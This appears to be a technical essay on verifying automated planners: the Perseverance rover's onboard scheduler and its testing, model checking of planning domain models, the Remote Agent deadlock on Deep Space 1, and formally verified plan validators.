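The scheduler first reads the state of the rover, including its battery charge. It blocks out the communication passes, whose times it can't change, and any activities that are about to start. Then it takes the remaining activities in order of priority. For each one, it starts with the times the operators allow and removes those when a resource is unavailable or a required earlier activity won't have finished. If the activity uses motors or instruments that must be warm, the scheduler adds heating before and during it. It then removes the times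 that would drain the battery too far and adds the periods when the rover must be awake. If any time is left, it places the activity there; otherwise it leaves the activity out. It doesn't consider lower-priority activities when placing an activity, and it never moves an activity it has already placed.

Suppose the battery has 100 watt-hours to spare. A drive needs 60 watt-hours at 10:00, when the motors are cold, but only 45 at noon. A lower-priority measurement needs 50 whenever it runs. The scheduler puts the drive at 10:00, the earliest possible time, which leaves only 40 watt-hours, too little for the measurement. Both would have fit if the drive had been scheduled at noon.

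Operators can prevent this by not allowing the drive before noon, and ground software helps them make such adjustments. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*, tell operators to expect activities to start as early as allowed nine times out of ten, even when that wastes energy. The choice of priorities also matters because it fixes the order in which the scheduler places activities. Gaines and colleagues call this choice difficult because one order has to work for many ways the sol might go.

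### When the sol doesn't go as expected

The scheduler runs again when the rover wakes up, when a new plan begins, and when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected. It also runs about once an hour while the rover is awake. The executive handles smaller deviations without rerunning the scheduler, by starting the next activity early or delaying it.

Rerunning a greedy scheduler after an activity finishes early is risky, because Graham's anomalies show that shorter tasks can produce a longer schedule. JPL's first release largely avoided this problem by keeping activities in a fixed order, so an early finish mostly moved the later ones forward. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) compares these plans to an accordion. The second release, whose features were available by May 2024, lets the scheduler reorder activities and add optional ones, which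 makes better use of the sol but gives up some of the protection of a fixed order.

Computing a schedule takes time, so an activity set to start immediately may already be late when the schedule is ready. The scheduler therefore places no new activities within a short period after it starts running, called the commit window. If the window is 60 seconds and the scheduler starts at 10:00:00, it can place new activities only from 10:01:00 onwards. If it finishes in six seconds, the rover may lose the remaining 54 seconds.

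JPL's engineers built a model that predicted the scheduler's running time from the number of activities, the heating they needed and the length of the previous run. They could have used it to adjust the window for each run, but *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that they decided the gain wasn't worth the extra software and testing. So the rover uses a fixed window, and the executive recovers some of the lost time by starting activities early.

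### A bound on the running time

The engineers also worked out how the number of steps in the algorithm grows with its input. Let *n* be the number of activities and *p* the number of preheats, the periods of heating before an activity. The formula that Chien gives is a polynomial whose largest power of *n* is the cube, and its cubic term simplifies to

(8 + 128(1 + *p*)³) *n*³.

His slides define *p* as the total number of preheats, but the formula makes more sense if *p* is the number per activity. A total would normally grow with *n*, which would make the polynomial degree six. The lower terms also depend on how many resources the scheduler tracks and how many intervals it divides the sol into.

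With one preheat per activity, the cubic term is 1,032*n*³. If each step took one clock cycle and the scheduler were the only program running on the processor, this term would take about 0.06 seconds with 20 activities and nearly 8 seconds with 100. The scheduler therefore works on a limited set of activities at a time, called the considered set. The others wait in a "hopper" and move into the set as the rover completes earlier activities.

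The argument that the scheduler terminates is that it goes through the list of activities once, and the size of the input limits the work at every stage. One part of an earlier design did not fit this argument. The time needed to heat a motor depends on how cold it is when heating starts, so the scheduler had to find a starting time from which the motor would be warm exactly when the drive began. It did this by root-finding, which repeatedly improves a guess until it is close enough, and the number of guesses needed is hard to predict.

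The engineers replaced it with a table that lists when heating must start for the motors to be warm at a given time. Suppose heating takes 60 minutes if it starts at 9:00, 50 minutes at 9:15 and 40 minutes at 9:30. The motors are then warm at 10:00, 10:05 and 10:10. For a drive at 10:10, the scheduler looks up 10:10 and finds a start time of 9:30. A lookup always takes the same time, but the scheduler has to treat temperatures as constant within intervals of 10 or 15 minutes. The executive corrects for the difference by checking the real temperature.

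Perseverance's planner always finishes with some schedule, whereas the planner on Deep Space 1 could search until its time ran out and return nothing. Tests should therefore look for activities missing from the schedule. Limiting the number of steps doesn't limit the running time, because more urgent tasks can interrupt the scheduler. JPL designed for runs of less than 30 seconds. In the first year on Mars, runs averaged six seconds, according to *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025).

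Chien classes this analysis as an informal method. The engineers reasoned about the algorithm, and no program checked their argument against the planner's 45,000 lines of code. They checked the code itself with reviews, tools that look for common programming errors, and tests.

### Choosing what to test

The schedule can change depending on how long an activity takes, whether it succeeds, the temperature of the hardware, and how much energy and time remain. Each run of the scheduler can therefore change the rest of the sol. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports between 5 and 55 runs per sol in flight, with an average of about 16. If each run had only two possible outcomes, 16 runs would allow 65,536 different sequences of outcomes in a sol.

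For the EO-1 satellite, testers had mostly simulated whole scenarios and varied their parameters. Reich and Chien considered this insufficient for Perseverance, because the rover is more complex and its surroundings and activities are less predictable. JPL's testers started with functional tests, each aimed at one capability, such as heating, waking up or managing the battery. They then took plans the rover had already carried out under the old system and converted them for the new planner.

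Most testing for the first release took place in spring 2022. Parjan and Gaines count 154 requirements and 32 "verification activities", or groups of related test cases. A table linked each requirement to the groups that tested it, often more than one, and reviewers judged whether the proposed cases were adequate. Reich and Chien later gave slightly different totals: 35 groups, 182 test cases, and 139 requirements and guidance items passed. Such a table ensures that every requirement is tested, but the tests may still miss some combinations of conditions.

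Testers tried out their cases on a lightweight simulator, then ran most of the official tests on a more detailed one that contained all the flight software and ran six to eight times faster than real time. Neither simulator included the real processor, so they tested computing speed on a slower testbed that did. They tested complete operations on a full copy of the rover on Earth. Test engineers wrote down the behaviour they expected, then checked the results for anything unexplained. In effect they served as the test oracle, whereas the Remote Agent team had largely used a program for this.

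The team had planned formal Monte Carlo tests, which would have drawn conditions at random, but dropped them because it had real plans and data from about 500 sols. However, operators had written those plans for a fixed timetable, with wide margins, and would plan differently once the rover could adjust the timetable itself. As with the Remote Agent, the 182 test cases were picked by hand, so they cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

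### Activities that depend on other activities

Parjan and Gaines describe two groups of tests in detail, one of which covers dependencies. Because the rover can move activities around, operators need some control over their order, and they can make one activity wait for another in several ways. The table shows whether the later activity may run under each kind of dependency.

| Earlier activity | "Completed with success" | "Finished" | "Finished or not scheduled" |
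|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | yes | yes | yes |
| Runs but fails | no | yes | yes |
| Never gets a place in the schedule | no | no | yes |

The choice depends on what the operators want. A picture of the ground after a drive is useful even if the drive stops early, so it would only need the drive to be "finished". An arm movement that is safe only at the intended spot should require the drive to succeed.

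In one test, activity B depended on A, and D depended on C. The tester sent a command that made A fail and left out the command sequence that C needed, so the scheduler couldn't schedule C. B should run whether the dependencies were "finished" or "finished or not scheduled", but D should run only with the second type. Another test used the kind of dependency structure that operators planned to use for drives. C required A to succeed and B to finish, D could run if C had finished or was not scheduled, and E depended on D in the same way. When the tester made A fail, the scheduler left C out of the next schedule, but D and E still ran, as intended.

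The testers also tried a dependency on an activity that didn't exist. Suppose B may run only when X is not scheduled, and X isn't in the current plan or the last two. Under the requirement, any condition that mentions an unknown activity counts as false, so B can't run, although ordinary logic would allow it. A mistyped name can therefore block an activity but can't let one run too soon. A tester who checked the software against ordinary logic would have reported a fault here, while one who checked only the requirement wouldn't have asked whether operators expected this behaviour.

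### Trouble with heating

By early 2024 the tests had revealed 57 anomalies, all of which the team resolved. Several of the critical ones concerned heating. The planner has to decide when two activities can share a preheat, and what to do if the schedule changes after heating has begun. A partly finished preheat is hard to handle because nobody knows how far the heat has spread into the mechanism. If the rover sleeps during heating, control passes from the main computer to another unit and back. The testers created these cases by overwriting temperature readings and editing the heating tables.

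For some anomalies, the team wrote a rule telling operators how to avoid the problem instead of changing the software. This took less work and could not introduce a bug, but it meant the planner worked correctly only on inputs that followed the rule.

Waldram describes how JPL brought the planner into use in stages. The copy of the rover on Earth made its first drive under the planner's control in November 2022. Between May and July 2023, the planner controlled the real rover three times: first for about half an hour with dummy activities, then with dummy activities plus sleep, heating and communication, and finally for a whole sol of real work. A two-week rehearsal on Earth in August met all its listed objectives except heating that continued from one plan into the next, which it met only in part. Several features stayed switched off because they weren't useful enough to justify the work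 of testing and supporting them.

The team also agreed on reasons to go back to fixed timetables. Hazelrig and colleagues quote one that begins "If thermal even so much as looks at us weirdly".

### Two years of operation

By 25 September 2025, according to Chien, the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols, with 10,688 runs of the scheduler and 11,864 activities that users had requested. The rover had driven 17.4 km under the planner's control. It returned to the old system only for special situations, such as software updates and the weeks when the Sun blocked communication. *Roving on the Edge*, by Maimone, Verma and colleagues, covers the rover's operations to December 2025 and beyond, but gives no newer counts for the planner.

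Operators did not have to abandon the planner in any of 384 plans. If only that counts as a failure, the 3/*n* bound gives a failure rate of at most 0.8% per plan. Activities failed more often. Waldram counts 25 anomaly reports connected with the new system by March 2025, out of 159 for the whole mission. Six of the 25 involved failed activities, which is roughly one such report for every 43 plans, based on the 257 plans completed by the end of January.

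He attributes one and a half of the six to faults in the planner's software, three and a half to errors in the heating data that people and scripts prepare on the ground, and one to a problem with a ground tool. The halves are for shared causes. As on EO-1, the description of the machine caused more trouble than the search program.

The 0.8% bound is doubtful because both the planner and its inputs changed. Partway through, the second release changed what the planner was allowed to do. More importantly, before sending each plan to Mars, operators build it with software that uses the same scheduling methods as the rover, simulate it, and change it if something goes wrong. Waldram writes that they caught far more problems on the ground than appeared in flight. Operators may therefore have fixed plans that would have failed on Mars, so the flight record reflects the work of both the planner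 and its operators, and the planner alone could do much worse on arbitrary inputs.

The operators simulate only the most likely course of the sol and react to real problems afterwards. Hazelrig and colleagues explain that the original idea was to "simulate the multiverse" and deal with every bad outcome in advance. They argue that simulating the most likely course is generally enough because the rover's work is regular. For example, most cameras operate in daylight, and instruments on the same arm can't all work at once. The content of the activities also comes from Earth, including the routes of two drives in December 2025 that NASA planned with the help of generative AI.

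Operators also avoid plans in which a small change would have a large effect. If the rover is slightly colder than predicted, heating takes longer, and an activity with little freedom in its start time may miss its window. The rover then drops it. Chien describes a remedy in which software on the ground adds a helper activity when a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of freedom. The helper starts 20 minutes earlier, and its only purpose is to make the rover wake up and heat sooner. This uses more energy, but a small error in the predicted temperature no longer determines whether the activity runs.

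These precautions require staff as well as energy. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left the robotic operations team between September 2024 and December 2025, and that the mission could replace only 40% of them because of budget cuts.

So far the planner has usually had energy to spare. In the first months, the rover had to discard about 20% of the energy it saved because the battery's charge was limited. In a later period of more than 300 sols, 96% of the optional activities, which run only if resources allow, ran successfully. A greedy scheduler does well when nearly everything fits. The planner has also operated through a Martian winter, but the generator's output falls every year. As energy gets tighter, an activity placed early is more likely to leave too little energy for a later one, and operators will have less energy for helpers.

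## What can be proved about the domain model and the program?

Smith, Feather and Muscettola's condition for correct plans is that the domain model entails the requirements and the planner enforces the model. On Perseverance, JPL supported both parts with tests and reviews, and also made an informal argument about running time. A proof of either part would also cover untested inputs, including those just past a point where the plan changes abruptly.

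### Searching a model for a bad plan

Suppose an engineer leaves one precondition out of the rover's domain model, so that *take-image* requires *at-rock* but not *camera-warm*. A model checker, a program that searches all reachable states of a model for violations of a stated property, can find the mistake. The engineer translates the domain model into the checker's language, so that each action becomes a step the system may take whenever its preconditions hold. The engineer also states a safety property, a rule the system must never break. Here the rule is that the rover never takes a picture with a cold camera.

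From {at-base}, the checker tries every applicable action. *Warm-up* leads to {at-base, camera-warm} and *drive* leads to {at-rock}. In {at-rock}, the faulty model allows *take-image* although the camera is cold, so the checker stops and reports *drive*, *take-image* as a counterexample. Adding *send-data* gives a plan that reaches the goal with one action fewer than the correct plan, so a planner that minimises the number of actions would return it. Once the engineer restores the precondition, the checker visits all seven reachable states and finds no violation. This proves that no plan from this initial state breaks the rule, whatever the goal.

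The proof depends on the rest of the model being right, so it would not reveal the earlier error, in which the engineer forgot that driving cools the camera. If somebody thought to check a second rule, that the camera is cold at the end of every drive, the error would show up because the sequence *warm-up*, *drive* leaves the camera warm in the faulty model.

In *Automated Testing of Planning Models*, Havelund, Groce and colleagues found a similar missing precondition in a small example about a drilling rover. Their tool translates models for ASPEN, a JPL planner used on EO-1, into the language of the SPIN model checker. They used SPIN to check the claim that the rover could never transmit data, since a counterexample would be a plan. SPIN returned a plan in which the rover transmitted before it had drilled, because the transmission activity did not require the data buffer to be full.

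After they corrected this, SPIN found no plan. The battery started with 75 units of energy and charging added 25, but drilling used 70 and transmitting used 30, which would have left the battery below its minimum of 10. They raised the initial charge to 85 and the capacity to 110, and SPIN then found an acceptable plan. A last check proved that no plan transmits without drilling first. Changing the capacity was harmless because the example was invented, but it would have made a model of a real rover wrong.

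They say engineers can inspect roughly 100 plans by hand, whereas SPIN can analyse billions. However, SPIN can run out of memory before it finishes, and they claim only to show "with high probability" that no unsafe plan exists. Their translation keeps the order of events but not their durations, so they could not check whether a picture reaches the orbiter by minute 100.

### Counterexamples that miss the goal

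Smith, Holzmann and colleagues (2005), in *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners*, had earlier used SPIN to check that possible plans have desirable properties. In one example, the planner had to schedule five activities that each produced a block of data. The buffer held four blocks, and two other activities could empty it. SPIN found a sequence in which those two activities ran first, while the buffer was still empty, leaving no room for the fifth block.

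Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, call this a false alarm. The sequence doesn't reach the goal of five activities, so a sound planner would never return it as a plan. An engineer who tightens the model to exclude it may also exclude good plans. They therefore look for sequences that break the rule *and* reach the goal. If *p* is the rule, *g* is the goal and F means "at some point", the checker tries to prove

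¬(F ¬*p* ∧ F *g*),

and the model forbids any further action once the goal is true.

They tried this on a competition domain about cave diving, in which each swim or photograph uses one tank of oxygen. The rule was that a diver must always have a full tank within reach when inside the cave and away from the entrance. When no goal was set, SPIN immediately found a violation in which the diver takes one tank, swims in and drowns. With the goal of taking a photograph and returning to the surface, it found no violation.

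Whether such counterexamples are false alarms depends on the planner and its users. Perseverance's scheduler leaves out any activity that doesn't fit, so the buffer sequence would be a genuine failure for a scheduler of that kind. In the diving domain, safety now depends on every user remembering to include the return to the surface among the goals. Shrinah and Eder's definition also excludes plans with unnecessary actions, although planners that give up optimality can return such plans.

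Their other experiments used artificial models with about a million states each, chosen to fit in 10 gigabytes of memory. If an error lay closer than the goal, the new method examined more states than an ordinary check, because it had to continue to the goal. If there was no error, SPIN examined fewer states with the new method, because it could stop at the goal. Each proof covers one initial state and one goal. They say no existing method verifies a domain model in general, because every method needs a fixed set of objects and a particular initial state.

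A planner can also search for errors in the domain model. *PDVer, a Tool to Verify PDDL Planning Domains* (Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat, 2009) describes a tool that turns flight rules, such as a rule that a moving rover must have its instruments stored, into extra constraints on a planning task. If the constraints describe forbidden behaviour and the planner finds a plan, the model contains an error. Other constraints test whether a rule holds only trivially, for instance because the rover never moves. In a trial on a few rules for a competition domain about rovers, the constraints did not noticeably slow the planner.

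When an incomplete planner finds no forbidden plan, it may have missed one. Raimondi and colleagues consider this potentially the most critical case. Shrinah and Eder avoided the problem by making their planner search breadth-first until it had covered every state.

### The same complexity as planning

Checking a model in this way is a planning task. An engineer can add a proposition *rule-broken*, which becomes true when the rover uses a cold camera and stays true, and then run a planner to find a plan that achieves both *image-sent* and *rule-broken*. Conversely, a model checker can find plans by trying to prove that the goal is unreachable. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2025) describes a real robot that used a small model checker as its planner. The robot planned several steps ahead and avoided obstacles in real time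 on a low-powered device.

For propositional models, both problems are therefore PSPACE-complete. *Correctness Requirements*, a textbook chapter about communication protocols, notes that even checking a finite-state model for deadlock, a simpler property, is PSPACE-hard. In practice, though, engineers can check a model before launch, on large computers and over several days if necessary, while the planner on board may have only an hour.

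Abstraction reduces the work by making the model smaller. Neither *image-stored* nor *image-sent* affects whether the camera is warm when the rover uses it, so a program can delete both and check four states instead of seven. Deleting 50 irrelevant switches from a spacecraft model could divide the number of states by 10¹⁵. The ASPEN translator makes such deletions automatically.

Engineers can also make the model smaller by replacing a battery's exact charge with "enough to drive" or "not enough". After a brief recharge, the smaller model has to allow both possibilities, so it may allow a drive that the real battery couldn't power. If the smaller model allows everything the original does, a proof about it also holds for the original. A counterexample may be spurious, so someone has to check it against the original.

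Bounded search examines only sequences of up to *k* actions and often finds a short counterexample quickly. It proves the absence of errors only if *k* is large enough. Every reachable state in the rover's model is at most five actions from the start, so searching all sequences of up to six actions would be enough. In the 50-digit counter described earlier, a search limited to a million steps would miss a fault in the state where all the digits are 1.

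### When the model is right and the plan is late

A proof that the model allows only safe plans does not establish how soon the planner will find one. The Remote Agent's flight report, *Remote Agent Experiment*, by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, describes many planner problems the team discovered in the last four months, after formal testing had ended. In the vast majority, the planner was operating correctly but could not find a plan in time. One cause was the loss of slack in the shortened mission. Another was that the tests were based on turns of at most 20 minutes, when some took over an hour.

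The planner also searched longer than expected in flight. On the first day it found a plan, but it backtracked far more than in a ground test the day before, under conditions that the team believed were practically identical. The team later traced the extra backtracking to a file of asteroid goals that differed between the spacecraft and the ground. A proof about the domain model could not have predicted the delay, because the model had not changed.

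Correcting a model can slow the planner. An extra precondition that rules out unsafe plans leaves fewer plans to find, so the planner may have to backtrack more before it finds one.

### The deadlock in the Remote Agent's executive

Executives run many tasks at once, and errors that depend on the exact timing of those tasks are hard to find by testing. In April and May 1997, a NASA group used SPIN to check part of the Remote Agent's executive, but not the planner or its domain model. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe the work in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

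A task in this executive that depended on a condition, such as "the camera is on", recorded it in a table of locks so that no other task would switch the camera off. A monitoring process slept until the table or the spacecraft's state changed, then compared the two. If a locked condition no longer held, the process interrupted the tasks that depended on it.

The group reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp code to a 500-line model with a few tasks and conditions, which took about 12 person-weeks. SPIN then explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states for each version in at most 20 seconds. The group checked that every task released its locks before ending and that every task learned when a condition it relied on had failed. They found five errors, of which four involved unexpected timing and the fifth only wasted time. The executive's programmers said that testing would probably not have found them.

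In one of the errors, the monitoring process compares the table with the spacecraft's state and finds nothing wrong. It checks a counter of recent events, finds no new ones and prepares to sleep. Before it does, the camera fails and the counter goes up. The process goes to sleep without detecting the change, and the tasks that need the camera carry on. The remedy is to make checking the counter and going to sleep a single step that nothing can interrupt.

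On 18 May 1999, less than a day after the Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, its executive failed to switch off the ion engine. One process had missed a signal in exactly this way, in a different part of the executive that programmers had written after the 1997 study. This left two processes each waiting for the other, which is called a deadlock. The spacecraft was not in danger, and the team stopped the experiment.

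According to Bernard and colleagues, the deadlock had not occurred once in thousands of opportunities on the ground. If there were 3,000 opportunities, the 3/*n* bound would limit its probability to about 0.1% each time, but this would apply to the flight only if the timing were the same. Timing depends on everything else the processor is doing, which was different on the spacecraft. A model checker tries both orders of two events, however unlikely one order is.

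After the failure, the NASA group tested whether their methods could have found it. Over a weekend, some of them read the executive's code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others modelled the relevant part, and SPIN confirmed the suspicion by finding the deadlock. The test was not completely blind, because they knew the failure involved communication between two processes and some of them recognised the pattern from 1997.

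The team also wrote a repair, but mission managers decided not to send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was unlikely to recur. The Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives a few days later with the fault still in place.

### Proofs about the planning program

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. Some tools only look for suspicious patterns, but others can prove that a program never divides by zero or reads outside an array, whatever its input, although the program can still return a wrong plan. To prove this, they track ranges of values instead of exact ones, which causes false alarms. If an analyser records only that a variable lies between 0 and 100, it warns about dividing by that variable even when the program has already excluded zero.

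Proving that a planner's plans are correct requires reasoning about its algorithm. Consider a planner that searches breadth-first and keeps, for each state it reaches, a list of the actions that led there. The initial state has an empty list. The planner extends a list only with an applicable action and computes the next state from the action's definition, so every list leads to its state. Any list it returns for a state containing all the goals is therefore a valid plan, so the planner is sound.

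The planner can be proved complete. It must terminate, because it explores each state at most once. If it stops without a plan, every action from an explored state leads to another explored state. No sequence of actions can therefore leave the set of explored states, so the goal is unreachable.

These proofs hold for every task the language can express, but a planner that is proved to terminate may still explore every state first, which can take far too long. A useful limit on running time requires an algorithm that does less work, such as Perseverance's single pass through its activities.

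In a formally verified program, a computer has checked every step of such a proof against the code. Such checking is much harder for a fast planner, which may pack states into a few bits, reuse memory and compute elaborate estimates. A proof of soundness can leave out the estimates, because a wrong estimate changes only the order in which the planner explores states. But a proof of optimality has to cover them, since A* is guaranteed to find an optimal plan only if its estimates are never too high.

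Researchers have fully verified some solvers for logical formulas, which some planners use to search for plans. One of these solvers, IsaSAT, has a proof, checked by the proof assistant Isabelle, that its answers are correct. It is slower than the best unverified solvers, partly because they use many optimisations that are hard to verify. If verification makes a planner three times slower, a search that took 25 minutes takes 75, and the planner finds no plan within a one-hour limit. Some researchers instead verify only the translation of the planning task into logic and use a separate checker for the solver's answer.

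Another approach is to generate the program from the domain model. In the workshop proceedings that Fox and colleagues edited, Marcel Becker and Douglas Smith describe Planware II, which generates a specialised scheduler of about 100,000 lines in a few minutes. It gave no explicit guarantee that the code matched the model. Becker and Smith proposed that each step of the translation also produce a proof, so that a certifying authority could check the proofs without having to find them.

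Bernard and colleagues recommend formal proofs for the Remote Agent's general-purpose programs because later missions could reuse the programs and share the cost of the proofs. The benefit depends on how many faults are in those programs. Bernard and colleagues attribute fewer than 10% of the planner's 233 problem reports to its search engine, whereas Smith, Feather and Muscettola had attributed 57 of 193 bugs to it, so the two groups must have classified faults differently. By either count, most of the problems would have remained even if the engine had been perfect.

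### Proving a property for a range of inputs

Because of input sensitivity, testing two inputs is a risky way to judge the inputs between them, but a proof can cover the whole range. In the rover's schedule, the rover drives for *d* minutes, then spends 40 minutes on warming, photographing and sending. The picture reaches the orbiter if *d* + 40 ≤ 100, so the schedule works for every drive of up to 60 minutes.

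An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula involving arithmetic can be true, can handle many such conditions at once. If an engineer asks for a drive of 30 to 90 minutes that misses the orbiter, the solver returns an example. If the range is 30 to 60 minutes, it proves that no such drive exists. *Using SMT Solvers to Validate Models for AI Problems* (Arusoaie and Pistol, 2019) proposes using these solvers to check planning and scheduling models.

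The proof about the drive concerns one fixed schedule, but a planner may switch to another. Symbolic execution follows the planner's choices by running the program with a letter in place of a number and splitting the range wherever a decision depends on that letter. In Graham's example with nine tasks and three processors, let task 4 take *d* minutes instead of 2. It starts at minute 2 and ends at minute 2 + *d*. Processor 1 becomes free at minute 3. If *d* is greater than 1, task 4 is still running, so only task 9 is ready and processor 1 starts it. If *d* is 1 or less, tasks 5 to 8 are ready too and come before task 9 on the list. Following each case to the end gives the makespan:

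| Duration of task 4 (minutes) | Makespan (minutes) |
|---|---|
| more than 0, up to 1 | 15 + *d* |
| more than 1, up to 2 | 12 |
| more than 2, up to 4 | 10 + *d* |

This proves that the schedule takes exactly 12 minutes whenever task 4 takes more than 1 minute and at most 2. It also shows where the schedule's length jumps. Shortening task 4 from 1.1 minutes to 0.9 lengthens the schedule from 12 minutes to 15.9, and tests at 1.5 and 2 minutes would not suggest this jump.

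The number of cases grows quickly with the number of unknowns. If every duration can vary, the analysis may have to consider every order in which the tasks could finish. Nine tasks can finish in up to 362,880 orders, and 100 tasks in up to about 10¹⁵⁸, although constraints rule out many. A planner that searches is even harder to analyze, because the analysis may have to split the range of possible values whenever the planner compares the scores of two states.

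A proof for a small range around one input is more practical. An engineer can run a scheduler once, record the result of every comparison and calculate how far the durations can move before any result changes. Within that range, the scheduler makes the same choices. If the times being compared depend linearly on the durations, the conditions for keeping every result the same are linear inequalities, which a solver can handle efficiently. If any comparison is nearly a tie, the range may be too small to be useful.

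Some rules can be proved without searching through states. One example is the rule that the rover is never at its base and at the rock at the same time. The rule holds in the initial state. *Drive* removes *at-base* when it adds *at-rock*, and no other action affects either, so no action can break the rule. The proof checks each action once and covers every initial state in which the rule holds. The same short argument would work for a version with a thousand rocks.

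Other true rules can be proved only with the help of extra rules. Suppose the rule is that *image-sent* can be true only when *at-rock* is true. In a state with *at-base* and *image-stored*, *send-data* would break the rule. A rover that starts at its base with nothing stored can never reach that state, but the proof has to show this. Adding a second rule, that *image-stored* also requires *at-rock*, completes the proof. Programs can find some of these extra rules, but in a large model the search for them can be as hard as the original problem.

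A proof about a range of inputs also applies only if the next input lies within that range. Grundke, Röger and Helmert (2026), in *Verifinsta*, check whether a planning task belongs to a domain whose designers have specified the legal initial states and goals. They turn the question into whether a certain plan exists, so the check can be as hard as planning, but their experiments showed that it is feasible in practice. They also found inaccuracies in existing domain descriptions and inconsistencies in a planning competition's benchmarks, so even tasks prepared by experts may fall outside the range that a proof assumes.

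## Can each answer be checked instead of the planner?

If engineers prove a whole planner correct, they have to repeat much of the work whenever somebody changes the search to make it faster. Instead, they can leave the planner unverified and check every answer it gives. To make this possible, the planner can supply a certificate with each answer, which is data that lets a separate, simpler program confirm the answer. If that program is correct, it rejects every wrong answer, whatever bugs the planner contains.

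A plan is easy to check, but checking a claim that no plan exists, or that no better plan exists, can be as hard as planning itself.

### Checking the rover's plan

A plan is its own certificate. A plan validator takes the planning task and the plan, and simulates the plan one action at a time. It checks the preconditions of each action against the current state, then computes the next state. Suppose a faulty planner tells the rover to warm the camera before driving:

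| Step | Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | warm-up | none | at-base, camera-warm |
| 2 | drive | at-base (true) | at-rock |
| 3 | take-image | at-rock (true), camera-warm (false) | plan rejected |

If the drive comes first, all four actions pass and the last state contains the goal, so the validator accepts the plan.

The validator never searches, so checking a plan of 100 actions with ten preconditions each takes about a thousand look-ups, even if the planner needed an hour to find it. The check is the same whether the plan came from an exact search, a greedy scheduler or a person.

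Even such a simple program needs exact definitions. The rule used so far for computing the next state adds propositions before deleting any, but other definitions delete first. Suppose an action *restart-heater* both adds and deletes *camera-warm*. The camera ends up cold under the first rule and warm under the second, so if a planner and a validator use different rules, the same plan can be valid under one and invalid under the other.

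### Errors in the validators

Most planning competitions have used a validator called VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox described in 2004. It is written in C++ and handles durations and numbers as well as classical planning. Patrik Haslum wrote another validator, INVAL, and tried to keep its code close to the definition of PDDL. INVAL is written in Common Lisp and is much slower than VAL.

*A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) reports bugs in both VAL and INVAL. VAL accepted some faulty plans and crashed on some correct ones, and INVAL ran forever on some correct ones. Accepting a faulty plan is the worst of these errors, because the user has no sign that anything went wrong. Abdulaziz and Lammich point out that VAL's many optimisations make it hard to see whether the code matches the definition of PDDL.

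They then wrote what they believe is the first formally verified plan validator. They defined a valid plan in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The definition is short because it can use mathematics that no computer could run directly. It takes 50 lines, compared with 163 for the corresponding code in INVAL and 224 in VAL. The three support different features, so the counts are only a rough guide. They then wrote an efficient algorithm and proved that it accepts exactly the plans that meet the definition. Isabelle generated a program from the algorithm, and its speed is competitive with VAL's.

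The proof doesn't show that the 50-line definition is itself correct. To reduce the risk of a mistake in it, Abdulaziz and Lammich proved several facts that should hold for any sensible definition. For example, they proved that a well-formed plan never leads to a state containing an undeclared proposition, and that the definition agrees with an older mathematical account of planning by Vladimir Lifschitz. They left out one feature of PDDL, a way of declaring that a type belongs to either of two larger types, because its meaning is unclear and validators seem to interpret it differently. Their archive of definitions and proofs, *Semantics of AI Planning Languages*, also contains a verified checker for the internal format of the Fast Downward planner.

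### When actions overlap

Plans whose actions have durations are harder to validate. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) splits each action into a start and an end, each with its own preconditions and effects. An action can also have an invariant, a condition that must hold the whole time the action runs. For instance, the rover might have to stand still while it takes a picture.

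The validator sorts all the starts and ends by time. At each time, it checks the preconditions, confirms that simultaneous events don't interfere, and applies the effects. Nothing changes between these times, so one check of the invariants covers each interval.

Suppose a proposition *power-free* is true when neither the motors nor the heater is running. Driving makes it false at the start and true again at the end. Warming the camera requires it to be true at the start. In the earlier schedule, the drive ran from minute 0 to minute 60 and warming from minute 60 to minute 80. The validator rejects this schedule because the end of the drive changes *power-free* at minute 60, the start of warming depends on it at the same moment, and the plan doesn't determine which comes first. If warming starts at minute 60.001, the conflict disappears.

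The original definition of temporal PDDL requires a fixed minimum gap, ε, between such events, and VAL's user has to supply it. With ε set to 0.01 minutes, VAL would reject the corrected schedule. Abdulaziz and Koller show that a definition can instead accept any gap greater than zero. Their verified validator calculates with exact fractions, so rounding can't reduce a small gap to zero.

The verified validator and VAL gave the same verdict on every plan that two planners produced for domains from the 2014 competition. The verified validator was always slower, but never needed more than a second. This agreement is reassuring for ordinary plans, but less so for unusual features of the language, on which the two may never have been compared.

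### Why "no plan exists" is harder to check

If a planner wrongly reports that no plan exists, operators may give up a goal and miss an observation. A false report can also hide an error in the domain model when engineers check the model by having a planner search for a forbidden plan.

When a planner reports that no plan exists, there is no plan to simulate. There is probably also no guarantee of a certificate of polynomial length that a program could check in polynomial time. If every unsolvable task had one, deciding that no plan exists would be in NP. But this problem is PSPACE-complete, just like deciding that a plan exists, because a program that solves one can solve the other by swapping yes and no. All of PSPACE would then lie in NP, which very few computer scientists believe.

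Plans can be extremely long too, as the 50-digit counter showed, but in practice people want short ones. If a task has a 50-step plan, those steps are a short certificate. If it has no plan of 50 steps or fewer, a certificate has to rule out every sequence up to that length, and there is probably no general way to keep such a certificate short. Similarly, proving that a plan of cost *B* is optimal requires ruling out every plan that costs less than *B*.

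### Proving that a goal is out of reach

Certificates can still be short for many tasks. In 2017 and 2018, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert introduced two forms of unsolvability certificate that suit very different planning algorithms, according to *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025).

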